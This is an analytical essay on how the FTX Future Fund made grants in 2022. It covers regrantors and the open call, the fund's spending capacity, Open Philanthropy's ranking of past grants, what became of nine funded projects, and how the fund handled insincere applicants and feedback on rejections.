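The Future Fund ran a competition for project ideas and put up forms on which anyone could recommend a grant, recommend a prize or express an interest. All of these produced less useful information than the staff had hoped, and they withdrew the forms.

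The difference may have several causes. The fund had chosen regrantors for their judgement and networks, and it paid them. Regrantors also controlled a budget, so they could approach someone with a realistic offer of money and help shape the project. Some told the staff that this had changed how they thought. One said they had become much less complacent and now asked how they could make a good project happen when nobody else was working on it. This testimony deserves some caution because the fund was paying the regrantors and chose which quotations to publish.

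The fund could estimate how much the budget mattered because it had decided partly at random who became a regrantor, with a budget, and who became a grant recommender, without one. If regrantors produced many more good grants than comparable recommenders, the budget was probably the reason. The staff did not publish that comparison in June.

### Whose time did the fund count?

The staff's main complaint about the open call was that it took about twice as long as they had hoped. They estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value in the same amount of time.

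Dominik Peters, a reader of the update, asked whether that figure included regrantors' hours. None of the staff answered in the comments. Another reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied that a fair comparison would be difficult anyway, because the open call presumably took far more of applicants' time, and an hour of an applicant's time should not count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,700 applicants spent ten hours each, and that 100 regrantors spent four hours a week for ten weeks. That would be 17,000 hours for applicants and 4,000 for regrantors, to move similar amounts of money. Even if staff time counted for nothing, an hour of a regrantor's time would have to be worth more than four times an hour of an applicant's for the open call to come out ahead. Peters's objection is a good one, but counting everyone's time could easily make the open call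 look worse.

Nobody had measured the value, so "more than twice" was an impression. It also combined two very different activities. A staff member who approves $14 million for an organisation they have known for years will move more money per hour than any open call could. But if another funder would have made the same grant, the staff member has added much less than $14 million in value.

Set-up time also makes the methods harder to compare. Staff spent much of their regranting time designing and launching the program, so they expected it to take less time to run later. A second open call might also have taken less time, because staff had learned where the first one wasted their effort.

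### How much money could the field use?

The fund wanted methods that could move very large sums. By mid-June, regranting and the open call had together moved about $58 million. Ordinary grantmaking by staff had moved $73 million, although the staff had never expected it to scale.

This comparison slightly overstates what the old method achieved, because Longview's $15 million went to another grantmaker, which still had to find projects to fund. Without that grant, the staff-led total is $58 million, the same as the total for the new methods. The new methods had therefore distributed about as much money as the old one, which was respectable for a first attempt but well short of what spending $1 billion a year would require.

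Regrantors' unspent budgets are better evidence about absorptive capacity. About 40% of the way through their six months, regrantors had committed less than a third of the money set aside for them, and more than half had made no grants. By ChainCatcher's figure, they had committed only about half of the money with one month left. They were this slow even though the fund paid them partly by volume and usually approved their recommendations.

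Regrantors may have left money unspent for reasons other than a lack of good projects. They worked part-time, and some may have been waiting for a better opportunity later in the six months. A few spent their whole budgets and received more. Most had budgets towards the lower end of the range, so the minority with millions to give probably held much of the unspent money. They would have needed to find large projects, which were scarce in every channel.

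The number of projects above the fund's funding bar limited its spending. The bar was the lowest expected value for money at which the fund would still make a grant, and with a lower one it could have spent much more. Some open-call applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, but the staff preferred projects that would start small and grow once they had shown results, and they received few of those. The one clear example they gave was the Atlas Fellowship, which they had funded outside the open call.

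Staff capacity was also a limit. The staff acknowledged that their cautious screening might have blocked some worthwhile regrants, and they postponed another open call until they had more capacity. More grantmakers might have found more good grants among the same applications. The fund's figures don't show whether it was short of projects or of people to judge them, and a new donor would need to know which before deciding whether to hire grantmakers or help founders start organisations.

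Four months is enough to give an existing organisation a larger budget, but a new one may need a year or more before it can use a few million dollars well. Small grants to students and first-time founders could therefore increase how much a field can absorb later, even though they use little money now. The 2022 figures show how much the fund could place at once, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same fields could have absorbed over five years of steady funding.

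The immediate limit matters most to a donor who wants to spend quickly. The average grant in June was about $500,000, so the fund would have needed roughly 2,000 grants of that size to spend $1 billion in its first year. At the $2.9 million average for staff-led grants, it would have needed about 340, and the staff had found 25 by mid-June.

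## Were the grants good ones?

No systematic study of the Future Fund's grants seems to exist. The available evidence is weaker: the staff's own opinion in June 2022, a private ranking that Open Philanthropy made that winter, and news of what became of particular projects. Most of the projects that left a public record were real attempts to do what they had promised. It is much harder to tell whether they made humanity's future safer, which was the reason for funding them.

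### The staff's own opinion

The staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants anyway, by dollars. Beckstead and colleagues offered this as a sign that the programme was not wasting money, but it measures only how often staff and regrantors agreed. Both could be wrong about the same project, and most of the projects had barely started. The staff acknowledged that some of the grants might look like clearly poor bets in retrospect, though few did yet, and wrote that the founders of new projects looked impressive based on their earlier work.

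The staff were also likely to agree with the regrantors, since they had chosen them and rewarded them for picking projects that the fund later supported. And because the figure is a share of money, a few large grants could determine it. The staff had doubts about roughly $6 million, which could have been most of the roughly $8 million in the 157 smaller regrants or little more than one $5 million grant to Ought.

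### Open Philanthropy's ranking

Open Philanthropy came closer to providing an outside check. It paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022, when FTX's collapse and a fall in its own assets forced it to become more selective. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how it then set a new funding bar:

1. The head of each team ranked the grants that the team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads. The list also included some grants by funders linked to FTX.
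2. If Open Philanthropy could have made only one of two grants, the one it would have chosen ranked higher. Rankers could split a large grant, since the first $1 million might be worth far more than the next.
3. Karnofsky's team estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5% uses it up in 50.
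4. They divided the ranked list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.

They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist causes in those 18 months was in tier 4 or better, and about 70% was in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have met the new bar.

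All of these percentages describe Open Philanthropy's own grants, so they don't measure how good the Future Fund's grants were. Karnofsky left out the FTX-linked grants because he thought the figures would be easier to interpret without them, and he did not publish a separate figure for them.

The percentages would be an unreliable measure of quality even for Open Philanthropy. The bar depended on how much money was available, so a grant could be worth making in October 2022 and fall below the bar in January 2023 even if no one had learned anything new about it. Karnofsky stressed that the other 45% of past grants were not "bad". The rankers were also judging their own teams' grants. They relied on rough estimates and intuition, often about projects too young to have produced much.

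The rankings also didn't measure how much better one grant was than another. Benjamin Todd asked in the comments whether the typical borderline grant was now two or three times as valuable as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, and said that longtermist grants were ranked largely because it was difficult to put numbers on them.

A few grants also had a large effect on the shares. Haydn Belfield, another reader, tried to reconstruct the list from public data and found 142 grants worth about $235 million, with more than half of the money in the ten largest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $38.9 million in one grant, about 17% of the total. If the rankers had put that grant in a different tier, a published share of 40% could have become 23% or 57%.

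The full list would still have been valuable, because people outside the Future Fund had compared some of its grants, or those of its sister funders, with hundreds of millions of dollars of similar work. Several readers asked Karnofsky to publish it. Others replied that people would mistake a judgement on one grant for one on the whole organisation, and that the tiers were too rough to be worth much. One reader suggested treating each rating as accurate only to within one tier.

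A few grantees volunteered to have their tiers made public, including the heads of the Atlas Fellowship, Lightcone and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which the Future Fund had also supported. Jonas Vollmer of Atlas later withdrew his offer because he did not trust the wider community to interpret the tiers correctly. Another reader joked about opting in only if the tier was pretty good. The main problem with a voluntary list is that grantees with low tiers can stay off it.

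### What became of nine awards

The nine awards below were selected because the recipient or another funder later published something about the work or the money. The selection can include failures and cancellations, but it favours organisations that still maintain a website.

| Recipient | Award | Purpose | The money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | About $14 million, staff-led | General support | Parent charity repaid all its 2022 money from FTX |
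| Ought | $5 million, regrant | Elicit, an AI research assistant | Listed as granted by June 2022 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million, staff-led | Scholarships and summer programmes | Reported as received by July 2022 |
| Manifold Markets | $1 million, regrant | Investment in a play-money prediction market | Listed as invested by June 2022 |
| Manifold for Charity | $500,000, open call | Letting traders give their winnings to charity | Approved around April 2022 |
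| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000, regrant | Summer course for up to 100 students | Received, at least in part |
| Clinical trials software team | Amount not given | Checking the design of drug trials | Received |
| Alignment Research Center | Amount not given | AI alignment research | Received, mostly unspent and later returned |
| MIT Media Lab | Amount not given | Fellowships for students | Cancelled |

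The six awards with known amounts total about $26 million, a fifth of what the fund had committed by mid-June 2022. A grant's inclusion on the fund's list is weak evidence that it was paid, because the list also included grants that organisations had turned down.

**Ought.** The Future Fund's staff supported Elicit as safety work. They hoped it would contribute to research on supervising AI by checking how a system reaches its answers, so that people could oversee systems whose answers they can't easily check. Ought (2023) announced in September that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and had raised $9 million. Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company. Ought kept a stake in it and expected to do very little itself for the next few years.

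Elicit now claims on its website that more than 5 million researchers trust it. As a product, it is the clearest success of the nine. But the Future Fund spent money meant for the long-term future on it so that people would learn to supervise more capable AI, and the number of users does not show that anyone has. Elicit later appealed to other funders, so it may not have needed the grant, though the early money may have been what made it attractive to them.

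**ML Safety Scholars.** This award has the most detailed public account. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, ran the course in the summer of 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that more than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. If the course used the full $490,000, each graduate cost about $7,800.

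In a survey, forty-four graduates said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one thought it less important. But the dropouts did not take the survey, and graduates had to complete it to receive their final stipend. About 90% of the graduates had already come across effective altruism or AI safety before the course, so it probably deepened an existing interest more often than it created a new one.

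Woodside also asked what the programme added, given that all the courses were free online. He pointed to stipends of up to $4,500, teaching assistants, deadlines and a credential. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, which is fairly good evidence that the money changed what they did that summer. But Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism and thought the stipends had probably encouraged it, though he believed the motivated students they brought in easily made up for this. He thought the real test was what students were doing later, and planned a follow-up survey for the spring.

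In June 2022 the fund's staff gave the Atlas Fellowship as their one clear example of a project that could grow massively, but Atlas announced its closure 17 months later.

The founders had offered about 100 high school students a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme, according to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022). They largely delivered this in the first year. Atlas counted 111 fellows from 18 countries at five programmes in 2022. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which draws on the charity's tax filings, reports 106 students and spending of about $2.9 million. By 2023 the scholarship had fallen to $10,000.

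In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), Vollmer gave three reasons for stopping. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to pay for that. The programme had helped talented students pursue ambitious projects, but to a "lesser degree" than he had hoped. And he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety directly.

The loss of FTX's money may explain part of the first reason, so the closure does not only reflect how well the programme worked. But Atlas had another large supporter. The wiki entry *Atlas Fellowship* records $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.8 million after its first grant. Atlas was a reasonable experiment that produced a disappointing result. Because two funders shared its cost, it is also hard to say what the second one added.

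**Manifold.** The Future Fund supported Manifold twice, once with a $1 million investment in a website where anyone can create a prediction market and bet on it with play money. The site still existed in March 2025, when Manifold told investors that it had closed its real-money version after fewer people used it than expected. A team of three planned to earn money from a job board and forecasting tournaments sponsored by technology and finance companies. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, a departing co-founder wrote that the company had achieved its original mission, but that further product changes now brought only minor gains.

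The other award was for a side project that would let Manifold's traders give their winnings to charity. *What happened to impact markets* says that the legal entity set up for this grew into Manifund. Manifund's first purpose was to create impact markets, in which investors pay for a charitable project early and a funder later buys the credit from them if the project succeeds. The $500,000 grant for a narrow idea therefore helped start an organisation that outlived the fund and had a purpose the original proposal did not include.

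The clinical trials team also changed course. It wanted to speed up the approval of medicines by writing software to check complicated trial designs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the team made its method about ten million times more efficient, released the software and showed it to American and European medicines regulators, who encouraged the team to use it first as a supplementary analysis. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team switched to AI safety. Two members went on to work at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

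A donor who cares mostly about AI may prefer this outcome to the original plan, but it is odd to credit the grant with it, because nobody made the grant for that reason. If a funder counts every change of direction by able people as a success, almost none of its grants to them will count as failures. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had also funded the team, generally approves of moves into AI safety but still wondered what the original project might have achieved.

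The grant to **the Centre for Effective Altruism** was the largest of the nine and is the hardest to assess. It was for general support, so it mixed with the centre's other income and paid for existing activities. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reported that the centre's parent charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Some of this was FTX money they still held, and the rest came from donors who had agreed to that use. The repayment didn't undo any good the centre did with the grant, but other donors may have ended up paying for part of it.

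The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI alignment, had spent only a little of its grant when FTX failed. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC described setting the money aside as a straightforward decision, partly because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It later returned the grant, minus legal and administrative expenses. If other supporters were ready to step in, the grant might have made little difference even had FTX survived.

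The MIT Media Lab had announced fellowships that would cover students' tuition and living costs, with $25,000 a year for research. It cancelled them on 16 November 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some researchers at leading universities never received the money they were promised, while others were trying to return theirs before a court could order it.

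### What nine awards can't tell us

None of these awards looks like a fraud or an absurd idea, which is mildly reassuring. But the sample is skewed towards organisations with something to report. It contains no grant of less than $50,000, although almost half of the fund's grants by June 2022 were that small. A student who spent a summer reading about AI safety on a $5,000 grant has no reason to publish a retrospective, whether or not the student went on to become an excellent researcher.

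Survival is also a poor measure of quality. After November 2022 projects needed another source of money, so the ones that lasted were those that could attract other donors or investors, or earn an income. Some good projects probably closed because nobody replaced the Future Fund's money quickly enough, and a few of the survivors might have raised the money elsewhere even if the Future Fund had never existed.

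To know what a grant achieved, one has to know what would have happened without it. The fund rejected about 1,600 open-call applications, and some of those applicants must have gone ahead anyway. Their results would be the most useful comparison for the funded projects. In *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, a reader quoted Beckstead as writing that the applications would not be made public. That was a reasonable promise to applicants, but it kept outsiders from identifying the people they would need for that comparison.

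Even with a complete list of outcomes, the grants might be hard to judge. One of Alexander's own grants paid for a survey on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The team finished the survey and published a good paper, but Alexander could not tell whether it would change anyone's mind or lead to more trials. Grants to prevent a catastrophe decades from now are even harder to judge, since even a successful project may leave nothing to observe.

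The average result may also be the wrong measure. MacAskill's argument for trying things rested on one great success among 100 grants. By that standard, five disappointments among nine awards would mean little, and the important question is whether any of the fund's grants led to something exceptional. Elicit has grown the most of these nine, but as a company with customers, so it is not an example of a project that can use $100 million of donations well.

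An outsider can still learn something from a simple check. *Review of past grants* looked up awards by the Long-Term Future Fund, an older grantmaker separate from the FTX Future Fund. One was a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that people can switch off. Almost two years later, the review found no mention of the game online. In the replies, one person argued that nobody could analyze longtermist grants as rigorously as global health charities. Another noted that the grant was made at the very peak of a funding boom, partly driven by FTX, when good opportunities were extremely hard to find.

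Both replies are fair, but checking on grants is still worthwhile. A funder can check whether a game it funded exists without having a theory of the long-term future. Alexander asks his grantees for updates after one year and again after three, and publishes their answers with his own comments. The answers are self-reports, and some grantees never send one. But the method takes little work, and it has revealed failures, including that of a researcher who found his project harder than expected and returned the money.

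### The studies that nobody ran

The Future Fund had an unusual opportunity to do better than this because it had scores for about 1,700 applications and had chosen regrantors partly at random. Parker Whitfill, the reader who commented on the June update, suggested three ways to use this information, all of which required the fund to assess both the rejected and the supported projects a few years later.

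Economists call Whitfill's comparison of narrow winners with narrow losers a regression discontinuity design. It needs a cut-off score, but the first reviewers' scores had no clean one, because the fund rejected 82% of the applications that scored 6 or more. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the jump in success at the cut-off by the jump in the chance of funding. Suppose that just below the cut-off, 1% of applicants got money and 20% of all projects succeeded, while just above it, 11% got money and 23% succeeded. Success rises by 3 percentage points and funding by 10, so the estimated effect of a grant is 3 divided by 10, or a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of success.

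With 100 applications on each side of the funding line, the study would have failed to detect a 3-point difference in success rates, because the margin of error would be about 11 points in either direction. It would have been better to score the borderline applications again after the staff had discussed them, and fund strictly by the second score. But even then, with 30 projects on each side and 20% of those just below the line succeeding, about 55% of those just above it would have to succeed for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

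Whitfill also thought the random choice of regrantors might show whether, for instance, those who prefer to give larger sums make better grants. The comparison with randomly assigned judges is imperfect, though, because regrantors looked for their own projects. If one regrantor's grants turned out better, the cause could be bolder judgement or knowing people with better projects. The difference might not matter to a fund deciding whom to hire, since it would get both, but the fund couldn't conclude that telling other regrantors to be bolder would help. The sample was also smaller than it looked, because more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June.

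The most reliable of Whitfill's suggestions was to approve some grants at random. The staff could have picked 60 borderline applications they could not confidently rank, funded 30 by lottery and followed all 60. At the open call's average grant of about $380,000, the 30 grants would have cost around $11 million, and the lottery would have saved the staff many hours of debate. The fund already accepted lotteries in principle, having used one to help choose its regrantors.

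These designs could have shown whether money helps ordinary, uncertain projects, the kind a funder adds when it lowers its bar to spend more. They could not have settled whether the fund as a whole was worth it. If most of the value comes from one grant in a hundred, a study of 60 borderline projects will probably contain no such grant, and the most exceptional applications may never have been borderline.

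No study of this kind seems to have followed, and the most obvious reason is that the fund closed so soon. The staff had planned to review the regrants from October 2022, but they resigned on 11 November. Whitfill's comparisons needed several years, access to the private scores and someone with a reason to contact hundreds of rejected applicants, and nobody had that job once the fund had closed.

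The collapse also made it harder to judge the grants by comparing grantees with applicants whom the fund narrowly rejected. Grantees went on to face missing payments, legal demands and an association with fraud, while the rejected applicants faced none of these. A comparison today would therefore measure the effect of losing the funder together with the effect of receiving a grant.

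## How did applicants respond to easy money?

Most of the roughly 1,700 applications to the open call had little to do with the fund's goals, so staff could reject them quickly. Beckstead and colleagues added that many applications looked "shoehorned" into one of the fund's areas of interest.

The applications were private, but some people also pitched their projects publicly in the comments on the launch announcement by Beckstead and colleagues. They wanted money to send books to young children in California, help the families of injured firefighters, promote insurance across the Commonwealth and build an app to save Mexican restaurants from bankruptcy. An ordinary charitable foundation might consider some of these, but they would do little to prevent an engineered pandemic. Several people asked for money after the call had closed, so they probably knew little about the fund except that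 it had a lot of money.

The fund was partly responsible for this. It advertised the call with what staff described as a "Twitter blitz". Its areas of interest were also broad, including economic growth and "empowering exceptional people", so someone who helped poor children learn to read could honestly believe they qualified.

One of the staff's most common complaints was that applications were vague. They preferred a first draft or a prototype to an abstract description of a plan. But they had also told applicants to keep their answers brief, which probably caused some of the vagueness. For a future call, they considered asking people to write more concretely about their plans and about how the work would help humanity survive or flourish thousands of years from now. Few people have a good answer to the second question, but it would at least have discouraged applicants who had never thought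 about it.

Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, although the staff wanted projects to start small. These requests were partly understandable, because the fund had announced that it could spend $1 billion in a year and had asked on its application form how much money a project could use annually at its maximum scale. One applicant couldn't tell whether this meant revenue, grants or the value of the social benefit.

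The fund set no upper limit on requests, but its application page set a minimum of $100,000. A person with a good $30,000 project therefore had to inflate it or seek funding elsewhere. The minimum saved staff time, but it was an odd rule for a fund that wanted projects to start small. Even so, six of the 69 open-call grants were for less than $50,000.

People already in effective altruism sent somewhat better proposals than the staff had expected, including some large ones that other funders had not seen. But the staff wanted fewer "meta" projects from them, which support the movement or other projects instead of tackling a problem directly.

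Few of the technology founders the staff had hoped for applied, and a reader called Locke_USA suspected that the three-week window was too short for them. Minh Nguyen learned of the fund too late, and only because the founder of a fellowship Nguyen was applying for happened to retweet it. Nguyen added that someone busy with a project would never have seen the call. If so, a short window attracts people already looking for grants and misses many of the founders the staff most wanted.

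### Two warnings about insincere applicants

Off-topic applications waste time but are easy to spot. In spring 2022, some people in effective altruism began to worry about applicants who would say whatever a funder wanted to hear. That worry has returned in 2026, now that shareholders in AI companies may donate large sums.

One writer on the movement's online forum had come across people who said they only had to pretend to care about a cause to get a grant, and others who saw a $10,000 grant as a useful step towards some unrelated goal. The writer had also heard of group chats devoted to gaming the application process. In this account, the money that tempted people was the Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 scholarship for high school students. One of the fellowship's founders replied that the money was for education only, but readers pointed out that students could take it as a lump sum once they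 turned 18.

The writer feared that applicants would learn to display the qualities grantmakers looked for, until those qualities no longer helped much in predicting who would do good work. But the writer saw a willingness to take risks on unknown people as a strength, and so did not want most of the obvious remedies, such as stricter grantmaking, tests of applicants' loyalty to the movement or an end to support for young people.

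A second writer argued that grift, meaning people taking the movement's money without sharing its aims, was a bigger danger than bad publicity or money clouding the judgement of well-meaning members. Losing half of all grants to grift would only halve the good they did, which is a modest loss when the best projects do many times more good than ordinary ones. The writer's fear was that the share would not stay at half, for these reasons:

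1. People who care only about money and power put all their effort into getting them. Sincere people also have to do good work, so they lose out in the competition for grants and senior positions.
2. Insincere people prefer colleagues like themselves, who are less likely to expose them. They try to push out sincere colleagues, whose behaviour they find harder to predict.
3. Leaders get most of their information from the people below them, who can distort it. Even an honest leader may not see what is happening.
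4. Sincere people find such places unpleasant and leave.
5. Unless someone intervenes, the insincere share therefore keeps rising until it is close to 100%.

The writer based this model on large companies. In one example, senior staff from other teams signed a memo opposing an incompetent manager's promotion. The company rejected the promotion but approved it in the next round, after the manager's allies gave the decision-maker bad information.

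The first step is plausible for a single application, but several readers doubted that it would hold over a whole career. They argued that anyone who wants a second grant eventually has to show results, and that a determined fraudster could make more money elsewhere. The need for results is a strong safeguard where results are easy to see, but it is much weaker in longtermist work, where a funder may struggle to tell a failed project from one that was never serious.

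The argument's later steps describe a hierarchy with many managers, but the Future Fund had about five staff. It also closed after less than nine months, so we can't tell from its history whether the share of insincere people would have kept rising. The argument applies better to a movement or a large foundation over many years.

Another reader argued, less dramatically and probably more realistically, that many people who mislead their funders start out honest and shade the truth only when a project goes badly and they discover they can still appear successful. A fund could therefore have this problem even if it attracted no fraudsters.

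Stricter selection may not help much either. One reader pointed out that a company that hires only the top performers in interviews may end up with people who looked up the questions and rehearsed. The same reader suggested combining easy admission with low pay, as one residential centre for effective altruists did. People who mainly want money will not compete hard for a small stipend and a shared house.

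### How a worse pool leads to worse grants

A fund can make worse grants without becoming worse at screening. In this invented example, a fund approves 20% of sincere applications and 5% of insincere ones. It always receives 1,000 sincere applications, but insincere applications increase as more people hear about the money.

| Insincere applications | Grants to sincere applicants | Grants to insincere applicants | Insincere share of grants | Overall acceptance rate |
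|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 5 | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 8% |

With 4,000 insincere applications, half of the grants go to people who only want the money, even though the fund rejects 95% of the insincere applications. If each dollar given to a sincere applicant does $2 of good and each dollar given to an insincere one does none, the average good done per dollar falls from $1.95 to $1. The acceptance rate also falls by more than half, so the fund appears more selective even though its grants are worse on average.

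To keep the insincere share at 2.4%, the fund would have to approve about one in 800 insincere applications instead of one in 20. That would be difficult even if insincere applicants were not getting better at pretending.

In this example, the fund can afford every grant it approves. If it had money for only 200 grants, it would turn away about 100 sincere applicants in the worst case. The Future Fund had more money in 2022 than it had good projects to fund, so a grant to an insincere applicant was less likely to displace a sincere one. Such a grant would still have wasted money and made the fund's experiments harder to interpret.

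### How much insincerity was there?

Nobody measured how applicants responded. When a reader asked the first writer for evidence, the writer cited hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and also thought that sincere people still far outnumbered the rest. The second writer had heard similar remarks secondhand, and had met one grantee who admitted that their project's case for impact was tenuous by the donors' own standards. Neither writer identified anyone who had won a Future Fund grant by pretending.

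Outsiders would have struggled to collect better evidence because the fund had not yet published most of its grants, as Peter Wildeford pointed out in a comment on Beckstead's May post. Bankman-Fried agreed, but said this left him confused about where the complaints about specific, unnamed grants were coming from. His confusion was reasonable, but his own foundation's secrecy made the complaints hard to support or refute.

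The staff's remark about shoehorned applications is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it is ambiguous. Researchers routinely describe their work in terms that suit a funder, and many then do what they promised. The fund had also published a list of projects it wanted, so it had little reason to object when applicants tried to match it.

The open call rejected 96% of applications, but a rejection rate depends on who applies as well as on how strict the funder is. Some people took comfort in the rate. MacAskill had cited a figure of over 95% in his essay, and one reader found it a useful correction to stories about free spending. Linch (2022), who worked part-time for the older and similarly named Long-Term Future Fund, warned in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that such figures can be extremely misleading. Elsewhere, Linch compared the Future Fund with Walmart,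 which had reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in Washington in 2014, a higher rate that does not mean Walmart was more selective.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a better comparison. It funded 196 of about 911 applications in 2023, or 22%, according to a commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* who had access to its database. The same commenter thought the Future Fund's bar was, if anything, substantially lower, despite its 4% acceptance rate. The Future Fund also accepted 18% of high-scoring applications, so serious applicants had much better odds than 4%.

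Insincere applicants might have flooded other funders too. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. The share it funded rose from 16% to 30%. An influx of insincere people lowers the acceptance rate in the invented example, so this rise is evidence against a flood, but it is weak evidence because the fund may simply have lowered its bar while money was plentiful. The commenter with access to the database said the acceptance rate was lower in 2023 because the fund had raised its bar, mostly because it was short of money, and because spam applications had probably increased.

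Linch later described some rejected applications in *Select examples of adverse selection*, with details changed to protect the applicants. One was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from community members, but the reviewers could not see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. An academic presented a common line of research as new. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant and did not explain why. In a few cases, Linch found credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data.

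Many of these projects later got money from other funders or private donors. Some donors said they had funded a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would, even though the fund had already rejected it. A new funder that moves quickly and doesn't ask who else has seen an application risks making the same mistake. But Linch chose the examples partly because they were interesting, and most rejected projects did not seem worth the cost. In another case, a different funder made the grant while Linch was still looking into minor concerns about the applicant, and as far as Linch could tell, none of the concerns came true.

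Careful screening can therefore prevent more good than harm. Someone from Manifold, the prediction market company, replied to Linch with an example in which one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them produces a net gain of 600, and a nervous funder might reject the one that does good. If there are instead two such successes and three failures that each do 1,000 units of harm, funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000 and screening becomes essential. In this example, applicants who merely waste the money count as harmless, while those who drive away honest colleagues, as the second writer feared, count as harmful.

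The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, a precaution that made its regranting programme harder to game. When a reader of the June update asked to see the list, Ryan Carey replied that making it public would make the system easy to exploit. Another reader, Gavin, imagined an applicant studying a regrantor's whole blog to design the perfect project, and knew a former grantmaker who had moved on partly because of all the flattery. Gavin also saw that secrecy prevented people outside the regrantors' circles from approaching them, and the open call, which had given those people a way to apply, was now closed.

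### Should the fund have explained its rejections?

The fund rejected more than 1,600 applications and explained very few of them. It had warned people on its website that it usually gave no feedback because the team was small. One person who had submitted two proposals received a rejection without being told which one it was for.

Beckstead gave several reasons for not providing detailed feedback. Writing it would have significantly reduced the fund's output for the year. Hiring someone to write it would still have taken the team's time, because they would have had to check its quality. And among so many rejected applicants, most of them strangers, someone would probably have used a badly worded reply to attack the fund on Twitter or threaten to sue. Bankman-Fried said it was impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications, and that the alternative was to make no grants.

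Linch said that when grantmakers reject a project they have seriously considered, it is usually because of doubts about the applicant, such as their competence or fit with the project. Those doubts are awkward to share, and a few lines of feedback rarely turn a weak plan into an excellent one. Applicants may also take a casual remark too seriously because it comes from someone with money.

Ferenc Huszár, a reader of Beckstead's post, thought the fund was contradicting itself, because if it could evaluate thousands of applications well enough to allocate $100 million or more, it must have learned something worth passing on. That doesn't quite follow, since a reviewer can often see that a project is unsuitable without knowing how to fix it. But Huszár was right that even a little information would help, such as whether anyone had spent more than a minute on the application.

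Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours defended the fund. He thought people underestimated how much work feedback takes, and said he would rather have a 20% chance of funding without feedback than a 10% chance with it. His odds imply that giving feedback would halve the number of grants, which might be true if the letters were long and personal. At 20 minutes each, 1,630 letters would take about 540 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work.

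The reader Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, replied that hardly anyone was asking for letters. Khorton proposed a few standard replies, such as that a project was out of scope, or that it was in scope but staff lacked confidence in the founding team. Wiblin conceded that choosing a reason from a list would probably be fine.

John Maxwell had seen such a system work at TripleByte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Interviewers spent about 30 seconds per candidate ticking boxes, and each box added a paragraph of carefully written advice to the candidate's email. At that rate, the Future Fund could have answered all its rejected applicants in about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Maxwell said TripleByte's experience showed that fears of lawsuits and bad publicity were much overblown. The comparison is imperfect, because reading that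 you used a debugging tool badly hurts less than reading that a funder doubts your ability to run an organisation. Still, Beckstead found the idea interesting.

Readers proposed other cheap methods:

- MaxRa, commenting on Linch's post, suggested sending everyone a list of the ten most common reasons for rejection and letting them work out which applied.
- Kristoffersson, in *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*, suggested scoring every application on several qualities and publishing the statistics.
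- A commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* praised a rejection from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which explained that the project was not near enough to the top of the rejected applications to get detailed feedback. The applicant dropped the project in that form and later thought this had been the right decision.

The Future Fund could have copied the last of these with little extra work, because it already had its first reviewers' scores. It gave rejected applicants no feedback, although the roughly 280 who had scored 6 or more had good reason to try another funder, and many of those below 4 would have done better to start again.

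Charles He, another reader of Beckstead's post, expected people to learn the categories used in standard replies and aim for a better one, which would make insincere applications slightly harder to detect. But the fund had already published its favourite project ideas and, by July, its grants. A clever imitator could learn far more from those than from a ticked box on a standard reply. Honest applicants wanted the list of grants too. A reader had asked for it in *Will FTX Fund publish results from their first round*, partly so that future applicants could see what the fund liked.

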